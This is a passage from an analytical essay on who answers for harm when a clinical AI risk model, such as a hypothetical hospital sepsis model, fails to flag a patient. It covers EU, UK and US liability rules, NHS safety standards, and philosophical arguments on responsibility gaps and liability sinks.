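The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, explicitly including software and AI, without proof of carelessness. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

The directive also helps claimants who cannot inspect the software. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Relying on secrecy, as SCHUFA did, would be riskier for a medical software company under these rules.

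A hospital may count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product. Retraining a sepsis model on local patients might qualify, while changing the alert threshold seems less likely to. Courts will have to decide which changes are substantial. If they include retraining, hospitals could be discouraged from doing it even when it would make a model more accurate.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for the software's errors only if the product is defective, meaning that it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A model sold with a stated sensitivity of 60% is expected to miss 40% of cases, so a patient whose case it missed would need evidence of something more, such as a coding fault or a much lower sensitivity than the developer had claimed. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to help people sue over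 negligent use of AI but withdrew it in 2025, so claims about a hospital's use of a model still depend on each country's negligence law.

### Named safety officers in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards that put a named person in charge of software safety. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Each must also keep a log of ways the software could harm patients and produce a safety case, a document setting out the evidence that the risks are acceptable. The officer must approve the safety case.

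A clinical safety officer is accountable for the system but is not expected to review each score. Having one officer addresses a weakness in the arrangements US hospitals reported, where several committees and executives may be accountable for the same model. A nurse who suspects a fault has one person to contact. The officer can also consider harm to patients the software does not flag, since "fails to alert" is an obvious entry for a hazard log.

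The standards cannot guarantee that the officer finds a fault, because an officer can have a complete hazard log without ever testing the software's scores. Earlier versions of the standards date from 2009, yet the errors in SystmOne's heart-risk scores lasted until 2016.

Doctors in England remain responsible for their own decisions when they use AI. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors across the United Kingdom, applies its ordinary professional standards to that use.

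### Automated decisions under the UK's 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations can now make many significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. But decisions based on health data still need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract.

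The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. This makes it harder to satisfy the law with a quick signature, but the Act does not specify how much time or independence makes involvement meaningful. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment, but they do not have to follow it because it came after the UK left the EU.

### Individual review and responsibility for the system

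| Rule | Must a person review each output? | Who answers for the system as a whole? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | No, but a clinician must be able to review its basis | Nobody under this rule | In force; guidance revised January 2026 |
| FDA rules for software that is a device | No | Manufacturer | In force |
| US rule on discrimination by decision tools | No | Hospital, insurer or other recipient of federal money | In force; enforcement uncertain |
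| US transparency rules for predictive models | No | Developer of certified software | End on 28 December 2026 |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, before a denial for lack of medical necessity | Insurer | In force since January 2024 |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, before a denial, delay or change for lack of medical necessity | Insurer, which must review the software periodically | In force since January 2025 |
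| Texas SB 1188 | Yes, for records a practitioner creates with AI | Nobody under this provision | In force since September 2025 |
| US malpractice and product liability law | No, but failing to review may be negligent | Hospital or developer, depending on the state and the fault | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, for medical systems | Developer and deploying organisation | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
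| GDPR Article 22 | Not always, but a person can often demand human intervention | Organisation that makes the decision, or produces a score that others rely on heavily | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Manufacturer, including a hospital that substantially modifies the software | Due to apply from 9 December 2026 |
| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | No | Manufacturer and deploying organisation, each with a named clinical safety officer | In force in England |
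| UK rules on automated decisions | Not always, but a person can demand human intervention | Organisation that makes the decision | In force since February 2026 |

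## Arguments about who should answer for an unreviewed prediction

The law can make someone pay for a harm without proof that they deserve blame. Philosophers usually hold that moral responsibility requires knowledge and control. Matthias holds in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among alternatives based on those facts.

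In a hypothetical case, a man is in hospital after a hip operation, and the hospital's sepsis model raises an alert at a score of 40. At 2 a.m. his score reaches 39, so no alert appears and nobody sees the score. By 6 a.m. he is in septic shock. He survives with permanent kidney damage that treatment at 2 a.m. would have prevented.

The night nurse could have examined the patient, but she did not know his score. The committee that set the threshold did not know about him, but it knew that a threshold of 40 would miss about four in ten sepsis cases. It could have chosen 30, which would have caught his case but doubled the number of alerts. The developer could have improved the model, but it did not choose the threshold and never saw his records.

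Nobody who could have helped this man knew he was in danger. But the committee knew that some patients like him would get no alert, and it controlled roughly how many. If it never measured how many cases the model missed, its ignorance would be a poor excuse, because it could have found out.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argued that machines that learn cause some harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so the operator can control it and accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

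Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from its own video which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer wrote a suitable algorithm, but the vehicle's decision also depended on what it had learned on Mars. Neither the operator nor the programmer could have predicted the accident, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

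Matthias also discusses software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame for those false alarms if everyone knew the software's limits. He says that having a pathologist confirm each diagnosis would not be a solution, because a clinic with a pathologist would not need the software. A health system that scores a million patients has a similar problem, since it uses a model precisely because its staff cannot assess everyone.

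One reply is that many risk models do not learn while in use. The original REACH VET model had fixed weights, so an analyst could calculate any record's score in advance. Its mistakes came from incomplete records and from people's choices about the inputs, weights and cutoff.

Another reply is that an organisation can predict how often a model will fail, even if it cannot predict for which patients. Matthias anticipates this in a footnote. He considers such statistics useless for assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not guarantee that a particular lift will.

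He is right about the particular failure, but people also answer for policies. A town that hires two lifeguards for a long beach cannot know who will drown, but it must justify hiring only two. Similarly, perhaps nobody is to blame for the man's score of 39, but the committee must justify the threshold of 40. If 40 was a sensible choice, his injury may be nobody's fault. Matthias notes that society spreads the cost of such accidents through insurance and taxes.

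### Preventing, explaining and compensating

Answering for a harm can mean having a duty to prevent it, explain it or compensate the person who suffered it. People who argue about responsibility often assume that one party must do all three.

Prevention requires control, which the hospital had because it could have lowered the threshold or had nurses check patients more often. Explanation requires knowledge, which in the man's case is divided among different people. The hospital can tell him that he scored 39 and why it set the threshold at 40, but it may need the developer to explain why the model did not score him higher. Compensation requires only money, so an insurer that had nothing to do with his care can provide it.

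A patient whose score falls below the model's threshold needs the explanation first, because until somebody tells him that the model scored him, he has no reason to ask whether its failure contributed to his injury.

### The treating clinician

Many medical associations want a physician to remain accountable when AI is involved. The argument is that patients need one professional who knows them and cannot pass their questions to someone else. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, "but always under human accountability". In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies calling for physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care, according to its press release, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*.

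This position has an advantage for patients whom a model does not flag. The man's doctors and nurses owed him care before the hospital had a sepsis model, and the absence of an alert did not end that duty. If the nurse skipped a 2 a.m. check because no alert had appeared, she should answer for that. A rule that made only the hospital or the developer responsible could encourage staff to rely on the software to monitor patients.

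But if she made every check that good practice required, it is hard to see what more she owed him. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents US medical licensing boards, appears to demand more. Its 2024 guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, as quoted by Law360, treats "failure to apply human judgment to any output of AI" as a violation of a physician's professional duties. That standard is reasonable for a diagnosis that a doctor requested, but taken literally it would also cover every sepsis score in a hospital, tens of thousands a day. The federation's position may change, since it now has a workgroup on AI systems that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026).

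Clinicians are unsure where their duty ends. Those interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* feared that patients' families could sue them for failing to act on a score or for acting too slowly. One imagined being off sick for a few days while a patient's score indicated danger. Another thought the liability would be smaller if a whole care team could see the score. These fears give clinicians a reason to avoid seeing more scores, although seeing them might help some patients below the threshold.

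Some patients also effectively have no treating clinician. REACH VET scores veterans who last had care nearly two years ago and have no appointment booked. Making "the treating clinician" responsible for such a veteran may only mean assigning responsibility to the last doctor the veteran saw.

The AMA does not want physicians to bear all the liability. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to one of its sections, reprints existing AMA policies. Under these policies, medical decisions generally require a "qualified human", meaning a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, and physicians should not be liable for a product's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about it. The AMA represents doctors and has an interest in limiting their liability, but its position is consistent, because a doctor can have a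 duty to help prevent harm without being liable for every harm that occurs.

### Blame for the nearest person

Making the clinician responsible can also be unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame when a complex system fails, even though she had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation but harms her.

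One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring fault in its pipes.

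Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. They raised the plane's nose when they needed to lower it. The certification rules counted an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilots a specified time to take over. The rules had no category for a failure in how pilots and software worked together, so only the pilots could be blamed.

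Elish accepts that the operators in both accidents made serious mistakes, but she objects to accounts that consider only those mistakes. The idea of a moral crumple zone can show that one person has received too much blame, but not how much that person deserves.

Elish also describes a case in which operators mostly escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give at least six patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

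The man who scored 39 is more like a Therac-25 patient than a passenger on Flight 447. The nurse could not see the model's error, which might emerge only in an audit. She is therefore less likely to become a crumple zone, absorbing blame for the system's failure, than a reviewer who dismisses a correct flag. Unlike the Therac-25 patients, who felt pain and reported it, a patient whose alert is missing has nothing to report.

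Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about lawsuits. They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from everyone else involved with the software, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine's other parts.

Lawton and his colleagues argue that an injured patient will sue whoever is easiest to sue. To win against a software company in England, the patient would have to find and prove a defect in a system that few people understand, under a 1987 law that apparently does not treat software on its own as a product. Showing that a doctor made a careless decision is simpler, and the doctor's employer can pay. The doctor could ask the developer to contribute, but the developer's contract may rule that out. Lawton, who runs clinical AI for a group of hospitals in Bradford, listed being "a potential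 liability sink" among his competing interests.

One could answer that the doctor loses little because the employer usually pays. Lawton and colleagues reply that a court must first find the doctor at fault, and that clinicians involved in a patient's injury can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress.

A better objection is that they predict what courts will do, but their later evidence concerns what clinicians expect. For *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (2025), NHS clinicians held simulated consultations with actors, using prototype AI tools for diabetes and childbirth decisions. When researchers asked who would be liable for a bad outcome, several clinicians answered "Me". This is good evidence that clinicians worry about liability, but it does little to show how judges will rule.

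The 2025 paper proposes "clinician responsibility plus", in which clinicians remain liable but share that liability with the people who design, produce and deploy the software. It also recommends that, until the law changes, AI tools give doctors information but not recommendations. That could help in a consultation, where a doctor might otherwise feel pressure to accept advice she doubts. It would do little for the man with the hip operation, because his score was already only information and the threshold prevented anyone from receiving it.

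### The deploying organisation

The hospital chose the model, the threshold and the number of nurses on duty. Only the hospital could weigh the missed cases against the alerts its staff could handle, and it has the records to count both. The AMA's policies partly support holding the hospital accountable. Under these policies, an organisation that requires the use of AI in a way that prevents others from reducing the risk should bear the liability, and health care institutions should not use AI whose risks they cannot manage.

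The organisation has clearer duties towards unflagged patients than the other two parties. It can measure how many cases the model misses, justify the threshold, and give staff another way to find patients in danger. It may not know how a commercial model works, which limits what it can explain to a patient. But it can still compare the model's scores with patients' outcomes, as researchers at Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model.

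Making the hospital pay for every missed case could backfire. Suppose its staff would catch 50 of 100 sepsis cases in time without a model and 70 with one. If the hospital had to compensate the 30 patients missed with the model but owed nothing to the 50 missed without it, it could save money by removing the model, and 20 more patients would go without timely treatment. A better test is whether a careful hospital could defend the model's threshold and the staffing. But if it could, a missed patient would get no compensation unless a scheme paid patients without proof of fault.

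### The developer

Usually only the developer can correct a commercial model, and one correction can reach every hospital that uses it. The developer can also include the cost of insurance in the model's price.

One company, IDx (now called Digital Diagnostics), has accepted this responsibility. Its system diagnoses diabetic eye damage from photographs of the retina without an eye specialist, so primary care clinics can use it. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, told the American Medical Association (AMA) that doctors are rightly liable for their own decisions. But a primary care doctor who uses his system hands the eye diagnosis over to the AI, he said, so the AI's creator should be liable for its performance. IDx bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News. The AMA now says in its policies that developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or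 treatment must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

Accepting liability also helps developers sell their systems, because doctors are more likely to buy a system if they will not have to answer for its mistakes. Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, note in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023) that developers may limit this commitment by negotiating a cap on what they owe a hospital, or by requiring the hospital to cover harm that was its own fault.

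Most companies that sell risk scores call them decision support, which implies that a clinician makes the decision. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that this label can conceal "decision substitution". They say that if software is too complex for any clinician to assess its reasoning in the time available, it has in effect made the decision, and assigning responsibility becomes impossible. Lawton and colleagues add that products classed as support reach the market faster and more cheaply. A rule that makes only the developers of "autonomous" systems liable therefore rewards companies for not calling their products autonomous.

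A fairer test would be whether a person actually considered the patient. By that test, the same sepsis model can support a nurse's decision about a patient with a score of 41 and act autonomously for a patient with a score of 39, whom nobody considers.

Even so, the developer is not responsible for everything that happens to patients who score below the threshold. The eye system gives each patient a diagnosis, which its maker can take responsibility for, but a sepsis model gives a score, and the hospital decides which scores lead to action. If the developer had to pay for the man's injury, it might be paying for the hospital's decision to set the threshold at 40 instead of 30. The developer should answer for faults in the model itself, such as catching fewer cases than the developer promised.

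### Dividing responsibility in advance

The clinician, the hospital and the developer each control something different, so they could agree on their duties before anyone is hurt. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) argue that legal responsibility for health care AI must be planned before its adoption. Lawton and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by the same pair for clinicians and software companies to share the risk through an insurance pool.

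A contract could set out who pays, and a safety case, which England's NHS standards already require, could record who must prevent each kind of harm. For patients below the threshold, the division might look like this:

| Duty | Clinician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | Examine patients whether or not an alert appears | Set the threshold, provide staff and count missed cases | Correct the model and disclose its known weaknesses |
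| Explain harm | Describe the care the patient received | Tell the patient about the score and the reason for the threshold | Explain how the patient's data produced the score |
| Compensate | Answer for careless care, usually through the employer | Pay the patient directly | Repay the hospital for faults in the model |

When many people share responsibility, it can be hard to tell who was responsible for what happened. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, called this the "problem of many hands." Each task therefore needs a particular person or team. For example, a hospital will not count missed cases unless someone there has the job and the time to do it.

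The patient also has no part in negotiating the contract. A large developer could use its bargaining power to push its share of the cost onto a small hospital, and the two could agree to leave out any duty to look for missed cases, since finding them creates claims. If the hospital paid the patient first, he would at least be spared a dispute between the two, but regulators might still have to require the search for missed cases.

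Contracts could also solve a problem that lawsuits handle badly. Suppose the developer promised that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 40. Among 1,000 patients with sepsis, the hospital expects it to miss 400, but an audit finds that it missed 500. The developer is responsible for the extra 100 misses, but nobody may be able to tell which of the 500 patients the model would have caught if it had performed as promised.

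With no other evidence, each of the 500 patients has a one in five chance of being among the extra 100. A court could reject all 500 claims if it required each patient to show that the fault more likely than not caused their injury. Under a contract, the developer could instead cover a fifth of each patient's loss. If the losses were similar, that would cost it about as much as compensating 100 patients in full. The hospital would have to cover the remaining four-fifths if it set its threshold carelessly, or an insurance pool would if nobody was at fault.
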